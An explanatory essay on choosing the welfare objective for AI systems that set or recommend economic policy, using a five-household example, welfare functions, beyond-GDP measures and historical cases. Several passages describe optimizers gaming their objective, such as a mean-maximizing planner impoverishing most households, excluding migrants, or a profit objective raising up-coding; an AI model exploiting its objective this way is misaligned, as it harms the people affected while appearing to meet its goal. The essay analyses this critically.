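# Which welfare measure an AI system optimizing economic policy should be given

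## The objective an AI system is given for economic policy

A welfare measure is a number or ranking of how well a population is doing, used to compare policies. Average income, median income and the poverty rate are familiar examples, and they can rank the same policies differently. Choosing among them is a problem in welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies how to judge whether one state of society is better than another. The choice has become a practical question in AI because a system that searches for or recommends a good economic policy needs an objective, which is the standard that defines "good."

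AI systems take two roles in economic policy. An AI planner chooses policy settings, such as tax rates, to maximize a stated objective. The planners in the research literature mostly work in simulated economies. An AI policy adviser, usually a language model, recommends policies to people who then decide. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of a related tool, which finds and summarizes policy evidence, with 40 users at Britain's Department of Health and Social Care. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has said that in his old job he would now rely on AI tools over staff economists for much of the day-to-day analysis, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*.

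### How an objective enters the system

One way to give an AI system an objective is through training. Researchers express the objective as a reward, a number that the system receives as it acts, and the training procedure adjusts the system to collect more of it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner this way to set income tax rates for simulated workers, who changed how they earned their living in response. The planner's reward was the resulting change in a measure of social welfare. The designer of such a system can use any measure as the reward. In a simulation described in *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a single composite welfare index was the only reward for the learning agents that represented government, industry and the population.

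A language model can instead receive its objective in a prompt, without retraining. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, propose changes to a tax schedule with seven brackets. They gave it the best rates so far and their score, and told it to aim for a higher score. The model reached about 85 percent of the best attainable score with the full prompt, but 63 percent when the researchers removed the cue to settle on a schedule that had worked.

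The objective can also be a score for comparing proposed policies, separate from the system that writes them. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit short programs containing a hospital's payment and bonus rules. A simulator modelled how medical teams would respond to each program, and the score guided the search towards better ones. They ran the search with a welfare objective, a profit objective and a mixture of the two. The profit objective alone increased up-coding (billing patients as more complex cases than they are), while the mixed objective eliminated it.

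Scoring of this kind also informs published advice. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated multi-agent evaluation to assess twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies. It recommended a phased strategy built on a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in an essay with the same title, evaluate eleven policies on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. A policy may do well on one criterion and badly on another, so choosing a single best policy still requires deciding how much of one to give up for another.

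### Predicting a result and judging it

Choosing an economic policy involves two tasks that are easily confused. The first is to predict what a policy will do, including who will earn how much, who will work less, and how much revenue the government will collect. The second is to judge whether the predicted result is better than the alternatives. Economists call the first a positive question and the second a normative one. Better data and models help with the prediction and can narrow a disagreement that rests on a mistaken forecast, but they cannot determine which of two correctly forecast outcomes a society ought to prefer.

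A small example, which later sections reuse, shows the gap. Five households have yearly incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000. The government can adopt one of three policies, and everyone agrees on their forecast effects.

| | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
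| Policy A | 9 | 18 | 28 | 42 | 153 | 50 | 28 | 9 |
| Policy B | 8 | 20 | 36 | 42 | 104 | 42 | 36 | 8 |
| Policy C | 16 | 24 | 31 | 38 | 91 | 40 | 31 | 16 |

Policy A adds the most income, but almost all of it goes to the richest household, and the three poorest lose a little. Policy B does most for the middle and takes 2 from the poorest. Policy C moves 11 from the two richest households to the other three, leaving the total unchanged.

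A planner that maximizes the mean picks A (50), one that maximizes the median picks B (36), and one that maximizes the lowest income picks C (16). All three planners use the same table, and a better forecast would not make them agree.

The same gap exists in systems that only make predictions. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a school that has money to help some of its students pass a final exam and trains a model to predict which students the help will work for. Even a perfect model would not determine which students should get the help, or how much passing is worth to each of them. One of the replies to Furman that Irwin collected raises a similar issue. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the same council under President Biden, wrote that a White House wants above all to know how a new figure fits its agenda, and that is a question about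 aims as well as data.

### The choices inside an objective

Anyone who writes an objective for economic policy settles at least five things, whether or not anybody discussed them.

1. What to count for each person. This is the individual welfare index: income, consumption, life satisfaction or something else. The table counts income, so a household that earns 2 more by working every weekend appears simply as better off.
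2. Whom to count. The table counts households, so a family of six weighs as much as a person living alone, and people abroad or not yet born do not appear.
3. Over what period. The table covers one year. The planner that Karten and colleagues built adds up welfare over the whole simulation at full value, whereas Wang and colleagues discount later periods.
4. How to combine people into one result, for instance by taking the mean or the median.
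5. How much inequality should matter. Economists often express this as a single number, called inequality aversion.

A social welfare function combines everyone's individual welfare into one score for society. In *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of the legal scholar Matthew Adler's introduction to the subject, Nebel (2021) separates the method into a measure of well-being, which gives each person a number, and a rule that ranks the resulting lists of numbers. Two planners can therefore disagree because they measure well-being differently or because they combine the same measurements differently. Mean, median and lowest income are very simple social welfare functions that use income as the measure of welfare.

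The welfare weights in such a formula show whom it favours. A welfare weight is how much one extra dollar to a given person adds to the social score, relative to a dollar for someone else. Under the mean, every dollar has the same weight. Under the median, a small gain counts only if it goes to the middle household, and under the lowest income only if it goes to the poorest. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that even equal weights are a statement about how to value people's gains. Karten and colleagues instead divide each worker's utility (a score for how well off the worker is, given income and hours) by the worker's pre-tax income, so the utility of someone earning 10 counts ten times as much as that of someone earning 100. Their standard utility formula also makes each extra dollar matter less as income rises, so the weight on a dollar falls faster than the weight on utility.

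The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.40 for the five households today, 0.50 under policy A, 0.41 under B and 0.33 under C. The Gini coefficient would be a poor objective on its own, because it is also 0 when everyone is equally destitute.

Economists often test a social welfare function against general conditions. One of these, the Pareto condition, requires that the score rise if someone gains and nobody loses. Few people object to it, but it ranks none of the three policies, because each makes at least one household poorer than today, and in any comparison of two, each is better for somebody. This is normal in public policy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, because most changes hurt some group for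 the benefit of others.

The transfer principle goes further. It requires the score to rise when money moves from a richer to a poorer person without reversing their order. Policy C consists entirely of such transfers, so every function that meets the principle must rank C above doing nothing. It need not rank C above A, where there is more money in total. (The principle is here about money. Nebel states it for well-being, and the two versions can come apart: a plain sum of well-being fails his version, yet it passes the money version if everyone gets less out of each further dollar in the same way.)

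None of the three simple measures meets both conditions. The mean rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, but it does not change when money moves from one household to another. The median does not change when only the richest household gains, and it falls if the middle household gives 5 to the poorest. The lowest income does not change when incomes change only among the households above the bottom.

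### Why the wording matters more for an optimizer than for a minister

Ministers also make these choices, but they seldom have to write them down. The United States Constitution twice names the "general Welfare" as a goal without defining it, and Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has clarified the term since. Economists need a specific welfare function to compute a best policy. Manski writes that they have had to conjecture one because society has not provided it, and that he bases his own choices partly on what is tractable to analyse.

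Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that political compromises often work because nobody spells out the conflicting aims behind them. A government can set rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether the loans are meant to save jobs or to get the money back. To automate the lending decisions, someone has to choose one of these aims or specify how to weight them.

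An AI system applies the objective it is given to the letter. When the pandemic stopped school exams in Britain, an algorithm set grades mainly to match each school's results from earlier years. It marked down thousands of pupils, and strong pupils at historically weak schools suffered most. It also left out small classes because they had too few observations, which spared many private schools. Its purpose was to prevent grade inflation, and Coyle stresses that nobody meant to widen educational inequality. The government dropped the results within days.

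An optimizer adds a further difficulty because it searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a fourth policy left four households with nothing and the richest with 251. The mean would be 50.2, so a planner that maximizes the mean would rank it above policy A. A minister told to raise average income would know that nobody wanted this. A ministry might also never find such a policy, since it can study only a limited number, whereas the training method of Zheng and colleagues compares billions of economic designs.

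A written objective can at least be inspected, and Coyle notes that some scholars welcome automation because it makes the trade-offs visible. But this works only if readers can recognize the value judgement, and technical names often obscure it. Zheng and colleagues call one of their objectives "utilitarian", although it weights people by the inverse of their income; Rosenfeld and Xu use the same word for equal weights. The sample planner prompt that Karten and colleagues print refers to the goal only as "SWF" and doesn't mention the weights behind it. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) multiplies equality by productivity and treats the product as an indicator of overall social welfare. *TaxAgent* (2025) credits its language-model planner with "the most favorable social outcome" of four tax systems, a phrase that refers to one particular balance of equality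 and productivity.

Even the scaling of an inequality measure can decide who gains. Suppose policies B and C are unavailable, so a planner can only adopt policy A or leave incomes as they are. It scores each outcome by multiplying total income by one minus the Gini coefficient. Policy A scores 125 and doing nothing scores 120, so the planner adopts A, and the three poorest households lose income so that the richest can gain 53. But with only five households, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.8, and a careful programmer might rescale it so that it can reach 1. Policy A then scores 94 and doing nothing scores 100, so the planner leaves incomes as they are. Both calculations are correct, and both programmers could describe their objective as a balance of equality and productivity.

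## What is counted, for whom and over what period

The table of five households uses yearly income as its individual welfare index. Alternatives range from a share of national output to people's own ratings of their lives. Many began as attempts to improve on GDP, the figure governments watch most closely.

### From national output to household living standards

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP per person divides that total equally across the population, but no household receives that share. Some of the output is new machinery, and some of the profits belong to owners abroad. People value output because it lets them consume, live longer and have some leisure, and GDP does not fully capture these benefits, as Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* points out.

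Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, note that GDP rises when a country fells a forest or cleans up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. Such omissions can affect measured growth. British output per hour grew by 7.2 percent between 2005 and 2018 on the standard measure, by 8.7 percent with unpaid work at home included, and by 9.9 percent with falling climate damage added, according to Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*.

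Defenders of GDP rarely claim that it measures welfare. They point out that growth has paid for schools and health systems, and that a single quarterly figure is easy to compare across countries. It also tracks broader measures closely: Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per person and their own welfare measure. But that correlation covers countries from very poor to very rich, so it is little help to a planner choosing between two tax schedules in one country. (A later section covers cases where output rose while typical living standards fell.)

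Disposable income is a household's income after subtracting taxes and adding cash benefits. It is closer to what tax policy changes, and the data are plentiful. Nobody has to guess how much people value health or free time, but only because the measure omits both. It also excludes the value of public services, so a household whose taxes pay for its doctor looks poorer than one that buys health insurance from its disposable income. In 2022 average income in the United States was nearly 30 percent higher than in the EU, but net disposable income was 50 percent higher, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

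Consumption measures what a household uses. Its supporters prefer it to income because income fluctuates. A farmer after a bad harvest or a retired couple living on savings may have little income and still live comfortably. But a household that borrows to buy food also looks comfortable by this measure, and illness can make a household look better off by raising its spending on medicine.

Both income and consumption need adjusting for household size. One common method divides by the square root of the number of members, rather than the number itself, because people who live together share a home and a kitchen. If the fourth household in the table has four members, its $40,000 income becomes $20,000 after adjustment, the same as the second household's if one person lives there. The method assumes that members share equally, but household data seldom show whether they do.

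Money also buys more in some places than in others. Statisticians correct for this by pricing a common set of goods, but they must decide whose tastes the set should reflect. *The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) notes that many different reference consumers could be used for the same group of countries, and that theory does not settle which to choose.

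### Income adjusted for health and leisure

Equivalent income puts health and other parts of life into money. It is the income that, combined with good health, a person would find exactly as good as their actual income and actual health. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, gives a general formula. With income on a logarithmic scale and health as the only other dimension, it becomes

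log(equivalent income) = log(income) − w × (h* − h)

where h is the person's health, h* is a reference level of good health, and w is how much the person cares about health relative to income. If the last term comes to 0.2, an income of $30,000 is equivalent to about $24,600 in good health, so the person would give up as much as $5,400 a year to be well.

The weight w can differ between people, so the measure can respect their own priorities. The main drawback, which Fleurbaey acknowledges, is that someone has to pick the reference level. Another is that a planner that simply adds up equivalent incomes would choose to cure the richer patient, because someone with $10,000 and the same illness would give up only about $1,800 to be cured. A social welfare function that gives more weight to people with low equivalent incomes can correct this, but the index alone does not.

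Jones and Klenow apply a similar idea to whole countries. They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a population, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction of US consumption, written λ, would make life in the United States exactly as attractive to this person as life in another country. In the simplest version, the answer is

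log λ = [(e − e_US) / e_US] × u + log(c / c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ_US²)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure (including time spent on work at home), and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The term u is the value of one year of life in the other country, so the first part of the formula converts extra years into consumption.

Jones and Klenow's main example is France in 2005. French GDP per person was 67 percent of the US figure, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But the French lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours per person a year compared with 877 in the US, and had less unequal consumption. Each of these differences added roughly 10 percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92 percent of the US level.

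The measure uses one set of preferences for everybody, treats life expectancy as a rough stand-in for health, and leaves out the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. In very poor countries, living for 50 years instead of 80 barely changes the score, because the benchmark version values extra years at the country's own u, which is small where people consume little. Jones and Klenow concede that this seems extreme. An alternative version values the same years at the US level, which makes the loss large. A planner dividing a budget between clinics and cash transfers in a poor country could reach opposite answers with the two versions.

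### Capabilities and life satisfaction

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Two people may eat equally little, one because she is fasting and the other because he cannot afford food. They consume the same amount, but only she has the option of eating more. The same income also gives someone who needs a wheelchair fewer options than someone who doesn't.

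Data contain little about options that nobody takes up, so measures in this tradition usually record achievements across several areas of life. A commission that Sen helped to lead named eight areas: health, education, living standards, work, political voice, relationships, environment and security (Alkire, Evans and Foster 2025). Fleurbaey describes another approach, which groups people by circumstances such as parental background and region. It values each person's opportunities at the average outcome in their group, and so ignores all inequality within the group.

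Critics object that someone has to choose the list and the weights. Fleurbaey adds that the capability approach is only one of several reasonable schools of thought, and so a poor choice for a framework meant to apply to everyone. Its supporters can reply that an income figure also involves weights, because it gives everything except income a weight of zero.

Measuring life satisfaction avoids the list because surveys ask people directly to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains that a WELLBY is a one-point change in that rating for one person for one year. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommended a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, and a CEP briefing from the London School of Economics (LSE) puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices. A programme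 that raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years would produce 400 WELLBYs, worth about £6.4 million at the CEP value.

*Wellbeing in policy*, from the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, notes that every person and every point on the scale count equally. This removes the advantage that richer people have when analysts value a benefit by willingness to pay. But it also means that moving someone from 2 to 3 counts no more than moving someone from 8 to 9. According to Fleurbaey, even Richard Layard, one of the best-known advocates of utilitarianism, recommends special attention to the most miserable people.

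A life satisfaction score of 7 may also not mean the same thing today as it did twenty years ago. Fleurbaey describes work by Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati, who found that people's current scores stay flat over time, even though the same people consistently say their lives have improved when they look back. If they remember correctly, average life satisfaction in the United States has risen much as GDP has, and the scores are flat because people's use of the scale has shifted. People in lasting hardship may also lower their expectations and report that they are content, which is one reason capability theorists distrust such ratings.

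The case for WELLBYs is largely that the existing approach is worse. David Frayman, a researcher quoted in LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*, argues that government analysis currently takes into account only some of the non-monetary effects of policies. WELLBYs also yield a decision rule specific enough to give to an optimizer. *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice* proposes approving a policy if its discounted wellbeing, divided by its discounted cost, exceeds a cut-off.

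### Dashboards and single indices

A dashboard reports several indicators side by side, whereas an index combines them into one number. Britain's dashboard has 59 measures, seven of them headline figures, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).

The most prominent recent proposal is *Counting What Counts* (2026), the report of the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed in May 2025. (It gives the group's views, which are not necessarily the UN's.) The group proposes 31 indicators in four parts:

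- Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, including deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.
- Fourteen cover current well-being, including household disposable income per person, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and time spent on unpaid care.
- Six cover equity and inclusion, including the Gini coefficient, a poverty rate and the wealth share of the richest 1 percent.
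- Six cover sustainability and resilience, including natural assets, produced capital and trust in other people.

Close to half of the dashboard's indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, for which many countries already collect data. The group accepted that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. It recommended developing a small number of headline indices, but its members did not reach consensus on any.

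The mean, median and lowest income in the earlier table of policies make up a small dashboard, and each is highest under a different policy. A planner told to "improve all three" has no rule for choosing among the policies. Adding the three figures with equal weights gives 87 for A, 86 for B and 87 for C. Doubling the weight on the mean puts A first, doubling it on the median puts B first, and doubling it on the lowest income puts C first.

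The other way to complete the instruction is to set a minimum level. Suppose the planner maximizes the mean while keeping the lowest income at or above a floor. With a floor of $9,000, it picks A. With a floor of $10,000, only C and doing nothing remain, and they tie. A floor prevents the planner from sacrificing the minimum for gains elsewhere, but gives it no reason to raise the lowest income above that minimum.

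Fleurbaey argues that officials who use a dashboard also choose how to rank its dimensions, but without noticing. If their decisions are consistent, they imply a ranking that a single objective could represent. He would therefore start from a theory of what matters, build an index from it, and use the dashboard to show why the index changed. Because people disagree about the theory, he recommends publishing several indices, one for each major school of thought.

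The expert group compares ways of choosing the weights. Statistical methods derive them from patterns in the data, which hides the value judgement. Equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, are transparent but essentially arbitrary. Panels of experts or citizens make the judgement openly, though the result depends on who is invited and how the question is asked. Weights based on people's preferences are better justified, but those preferences are hard to measure.

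### A change of index that reverses a ranking

*A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026), a study for the JRC, shows how much the choice of measure matters. From 2010 to 2023, GDP per person grew by 25 percent in the United States and 17 percent in the EU. An index of current wellbeing rose by 9.5 points in the EU and 1.2 in the United States. A broader index, which also covers nature, inequality, institutions and resources for the future, rose by 4.0 points in the EU and fell by 0.5 in the United States.

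Those differences are in growth, but the ranking by level also reverses when the JRC uses equivalent income, adjusted for life expectancy and for inequality in both income and length of life. Da Costa (2025) explains this reversal in *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy*. In 2022, average post-tax income among adults in the EU was about 0.7 of the US level. Including life expectancy raised the ratio to about 0.8. The EU moved ahead only when Da Costa also gave priority to people with short lives and low incomes. It was ahead by 2022 with a mild priority, and in every year examined since 2000 with a strong one.

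The reversal also depends on the value placed on a year of life. In his main settings, Da Costa values it at about three times average income in the EU and four and a half times in the United States. He also gives a simpler formula in which a year of life is worth one year's income. Putting his 2022 figures into this formula, with a moderate priority for the worst-off, gives about $46,900 for the EU and $48,800 for the United States, so the US stays ahead.

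The JRC calls its equivalent-income measure experimental. The United States also still leads on average life satisfaction, by 6.72 to 6.58 in 2023, and on resources for the future. An AI policy adviser could therefore recommend either economy as a model without misstating any facts.

### Whose welfare counts

National statistics mostly describe residents. Suppose a sixth household moves to the country in the table, which raises its income from $5,000 to $15,000. Nobody loses, yet the residents' mean falls from $40,000 to about $35,800. A planner that maximizes this mean would keep the household out. (A later section covers how an optimizer can raise an average by changing who is in it.) A planner that counts only citizens would be indifferent, and one that counts the migrants both before and after the move would record a gain of $10,000. Counting only citizens is also odd, because it includes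 emigrants who have been away for decades and excludes foreign residents who pay taxes.

The available data can also determine who is counted, without anyone deciding it. Da Costa's income data cover only adults, and according to the CEP briefing, children have had no equivalent of the WELLBY. For people abroad, the High-Level Expert Group found no indicators that give a comprehensive view of how one country's actions affect others, and recommended developing some.

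Future people have no incomes to record and cannot answer surveys, so the expert group represents them through the produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital they will inherit. It warns against relying on a single total, in which new factories could hide the loss of forests and fisheries. Policies can also change how many people will live. Other things equal, a planner maximizing total welfare would favor adding people whose lives are good, whereas one maximizing average welfare would favor adding them only if they were better off than average.

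### Discounting

A planner that looks beyond one year needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. At a rate r, a benefit of B after t years counts today as B / (1 + r)^t. Suppose a sea wall costs $20 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in 50 years. The benefit counts today as $60.8 million at 1 percent, $22.8 million at 3 percent and $8.7 million at 5 percent. With the same flood forecast, the planner builds the wall at 1 or 3 percent but rejects it at 5 percent.

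There are good reasons to discount future money. If people in 50 years are richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them, and a disaster may mean that nobody is there to benefit. Discounting welfare merely because it comes later is harder to defend, since it makes a person count for less because of when they were born. WELLBYs already measure welfare, in the form of life satisfaction, so the argument that future people will be richer doesn't justify discounting them.

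Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, has a discount factor as a standard setting. A factor of 0.95 per simulated year equals a discount rate of about 5 percent. A programmer who chose that factor only to keep the training stable would also have built a planner that rejects the sea wall.

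## Maximizing the total, and cases where it rose while typical welfare fell

A planner that maximizes total income, or mean income in a fixed population, gives every dollar the same weight. It would take $1,000 from the poorest household in the table if this raised the richest household's income by $1,001.

Weighting every dollar equally is different from weighting everyone's well-being equally, because an extra $1,000 probably does more for a household on $10,000 than for one on $100,000. Equal weights on dollars therefore need a separate justification.

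### The Kaldor–Hicks test

The Pareto condition rarely settles a choice between real policies. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker standard. A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never do so.

Policy A passes because the two richest households gain a total of 55 (in thousands of dollars a year) and the other three lose a total of 5. If the richest household gave those three the 5 they lost, the incomes would be 10, 20, 30, 42 and 148, and nobody would be worse off than today. Policy B also passes, since its winners gain 12 and its only loser loses 2. Policy C does not, because its winners gain 11 and its losers lose 11, so full compensation would put everyone back where they started.

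If income is all that matters and prices stay the same, the test amounts to comparing total incomes. It becomes less reliable when a policy changes prices. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a policy and its repeal can then both pass.

Amartya Sen, among others, has objected that a compensation test is unnecessary if the winners do compensate the losers, because the result already meets the Pareto condition. If they don't, the poorest household has $9,000 instead of $10,000 and does not benefit from compensation it could have received but didn't.

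Hicks answered that a government following the test would adopt many policies, and that almost everyone would come out ahead over time. This is much less plausible if the same households lose each time, and an optimizer that searches for the highest total is not rewarded for spreading the losses across different people.

### Output first, redistribution afterwards

A better argument for the total accepts that distribution matters but leaves it to the tax system. Suppose a government likes what policy C does for the poorest. It could adopt policy A instead and then tax the richest household by 16 to top up the three poorest. The incomes would be 16, 24, 31, 42 and 137, so every household would have at least as much as under C. Redistribution usually wastes something, through administration and weaker incentives to earn. But the richest household has 62 more under A than under C, so it could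 pay up to 62 in tax without being worse off than under C. Since the three poorest need only 16, nearly three quarters of that tax could be wasted.

*On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy* (Kaplow 2004) develops this argument in detail. Suppose a public project is worth $100 to each person and costs $90 per person. A flat charge of $90 pays for it and leaves everyone $10 better off. Suppose instead the project is a larger police force, which is worth more to richer people because they have more to lose to theft, and everyone values it at 1 percent of their income. The government can raise everyone's tax by 1 percent of income. If the project is worth more than it costs, the tax will raise more than is needed to pay for it, and the government can return the surplus.

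The higher tax does not discourage work in this example, because someone who earns an extra $100 pays $1 more in tax but police protection becomes worth $1 more to them. Kaplow generalizes the idea by pairing each policy with a tax change that cancels its effect on the distribution of income. In the basic case, people then work as much as before, and everyone can gain if the total benefits exceed the total costs.

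Kaplow recommends splitting the analysis into two steps. Specialists in health or transport would look for policies that pass this cost-benefit test. Other analysts would study how much to redistribute, which requires a social welfare function. So Kaplow defends maximizing the total for everything except the tax and benefit system.

Kaplow also describes cases in which the simple rule goes wrong. Better beaches make leisure more attractive, so people may work less. People with the same income may value a park very differently, and a tax based on income cannot compensate each of them exactly. Collecting taxes also costs money. He argues that such complications don't consistently favor either more or fewer public projects, so they don't justify a general bias either way.

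The main weakness of the argument is that the second step may never happen. A ministry can adopt policy A without power over taxes, and the legislature may do nothing. Kaplow suggests assuming, as a first approximation, that a single project will not change how much a country redistributes in the long run. This political forecast could be wrong, for instance if policy A also gives the richest household more political influence.

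The cost of redistributing also depends on where the gain came from. If policy A is a new port, the government can probably tax some of the gain without losing the rest. But if policy A is a cut in the top tax rate that led the richest household to earn more, taxing the money back would undo the policy. The output-first argument is therefore weakest for an AI planner that sets taxes, because redistribution is part of its task.

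### Ireland in 2015

Output can grow without a matching rise in typical living standards. Typical households may become poorer or gain more slowly than the total, or the total may rise only in the statistics, as it did in Ireland.

In July 2016 Irish statisticians announced that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. An earlier estimate was 7.8 percent (MerrionStreet, *Significant GNP increase in 2015*, 2016). Much of the difference came from companies that had moved large balance sheets to Ireland (record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, 2016). Once a patent belongs to an Irish subsidiary, the income it earns can count as Irish output, even if the factories and customers are elsewhere.

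Gross national product (GNP), which leaves out profits owed to foreign owners, also rose by 18.7 percent. GNP doesn't subtract depreciation, the yearly loss in value of a company's assets, and depreciation on the relocated assets was large.

The arithmetic was correct. The Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) defended the result as an accurate picture of a highly globalized economy, produced under international rules, and the EU's statistical agency verified it. But critics abroad mocked it as "leprechaun economics", according to The Irish Times' *CSO acknowledges problems with headline indicators*. The statistics office convened a review group chaired by the governor of the central bank, and the group reported in February 2017.

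The group proposed a new measure, modified gross national income (GNI*). It excludes depreciation on relocated assets and the effect of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland, according to a later Oireachtas (2017) record. In 2016, GNI* was about a third smaller than GDP.

The gap between Irish output and Irish living standards in 2015 was mostly a statistical artefact. Employment was growing and typical households were not becoming poorer, but their living standards did not rise by 26 percent as output did. The higher GDP figure also affected other targets. The finance minister announced that government debt would be 80 percent of GDP in 2016, instead of the 88 percent forecast that summer, largely because GDP was now larger. A planner that maximized GDP would have learned that attracting corporate balance sheets works better than building any school or hospital, and one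 that minimized the debt ratio would have learned much the same.

### Britain's industrial revolution

Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent while the average wage, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 percent, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009). Allen estimates that profits grew from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth.

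In his model, new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and the owners invested much of that income. Wages began to catch up once enough capital had accumulated, rising by 123 percent from 1840 to 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 percent. The pause lasted about two generations, and many of the workers who went without died before wages recovered, though someone who favours maximizing output could say that it financed the later gains.

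Historians disagree about the wage figures, which Allen took from Charles Feinstein. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in cities. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, relied on building workers' wages and believes that manual workers' real incomes grew much faster than output per person.

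Much of this dispute is about the cost of living. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen built a price index from what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. The two sides also disagree about output. Clark thinks earlier historians underestimated national income in 1801, which would mean it grew more slowly afterwards. Allen objects that Clark's evidence comes from newly let property, whose rents rose faster than average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars.

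Newer estimates of output narrow the gap between output and wage growth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, combined them with Allen's wage series and found that output per worker rose by 43.9 percent from 1770 to 1840, while real wages rose by 27.1 percent. Crafts also reports results from rival wage series for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by about 38 percent. Real wages rose by 46.5 percent in a later series by Clark and by 35 percent in one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these two, but they show that whether workers fell behind can depend on the series used.

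Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income changed little. This is consistent with wages lagging behind output because the two comparisons use different prices. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, but the goods workers bought did not fall in price as much. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 39.8 percent, nearly as much as output per worker. Profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners. The relevant measure of workers' welfare, though, is what their wages could buy.

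In all of these series, the average real wage was higher in 1840 than in 1780. It rose slowly during Engels' pause, and it probably lagged behind output by less than Allen first estimated.

Some workers' real wages did fall. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, after the power loom arrived, while prices fell by far less. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The power loom would probably have passed the Kaldor–Hicks test, since the buyers of cheap cloth could have compensated the weavers and still gained. Nobody arranged that compensation, and Parliament rejected the weavers' requests for a minimum wage.

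### The United States before the Civil War

Average income in the United States grew by 60 percent between 1820 and 1860, but Americans born towards the end of this period were shorter as adults than those born earlier. Historians use average height as an indicator of health because poor food and frequent illness in childhood stunt growth. They call the combination of rising income and falling height the Antebellum Puzzle.

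Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, attribute the fall in typical welfare largely to food. Farm products became much more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so families ate less and bought more of other things. The benefits of growth were also shared unevenly. They cite one estimate that the supply of calories fell by 11 percent and that of protein by 18 percent between 1840 and 1850.

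Life expectancy also appears to have fallen, although the evidence is limited because few reliable mortality tables cover places outside Massachusetts. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that adjusting for higher mortality reduces the growth rate of US income per person between 1790 and 1860 by nearly 40 percent.

The height evidence may be biased because much of it comes from army volunteers. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, argue that a growing economy offers tall, healthy men better jobs outside the army, so volunteers could become shorter even if the population did not. They found the decline in height mainly in samples with this kind of selection.

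Komlos and A'Hearn reply that the timing does not fit. Men who joined the Union Army later in the Civil War were shorter, but historians already compare men who enlisted in the same year. Within most enlistment years, those born later were still shorter, by 0.26 to 0.82 inches.

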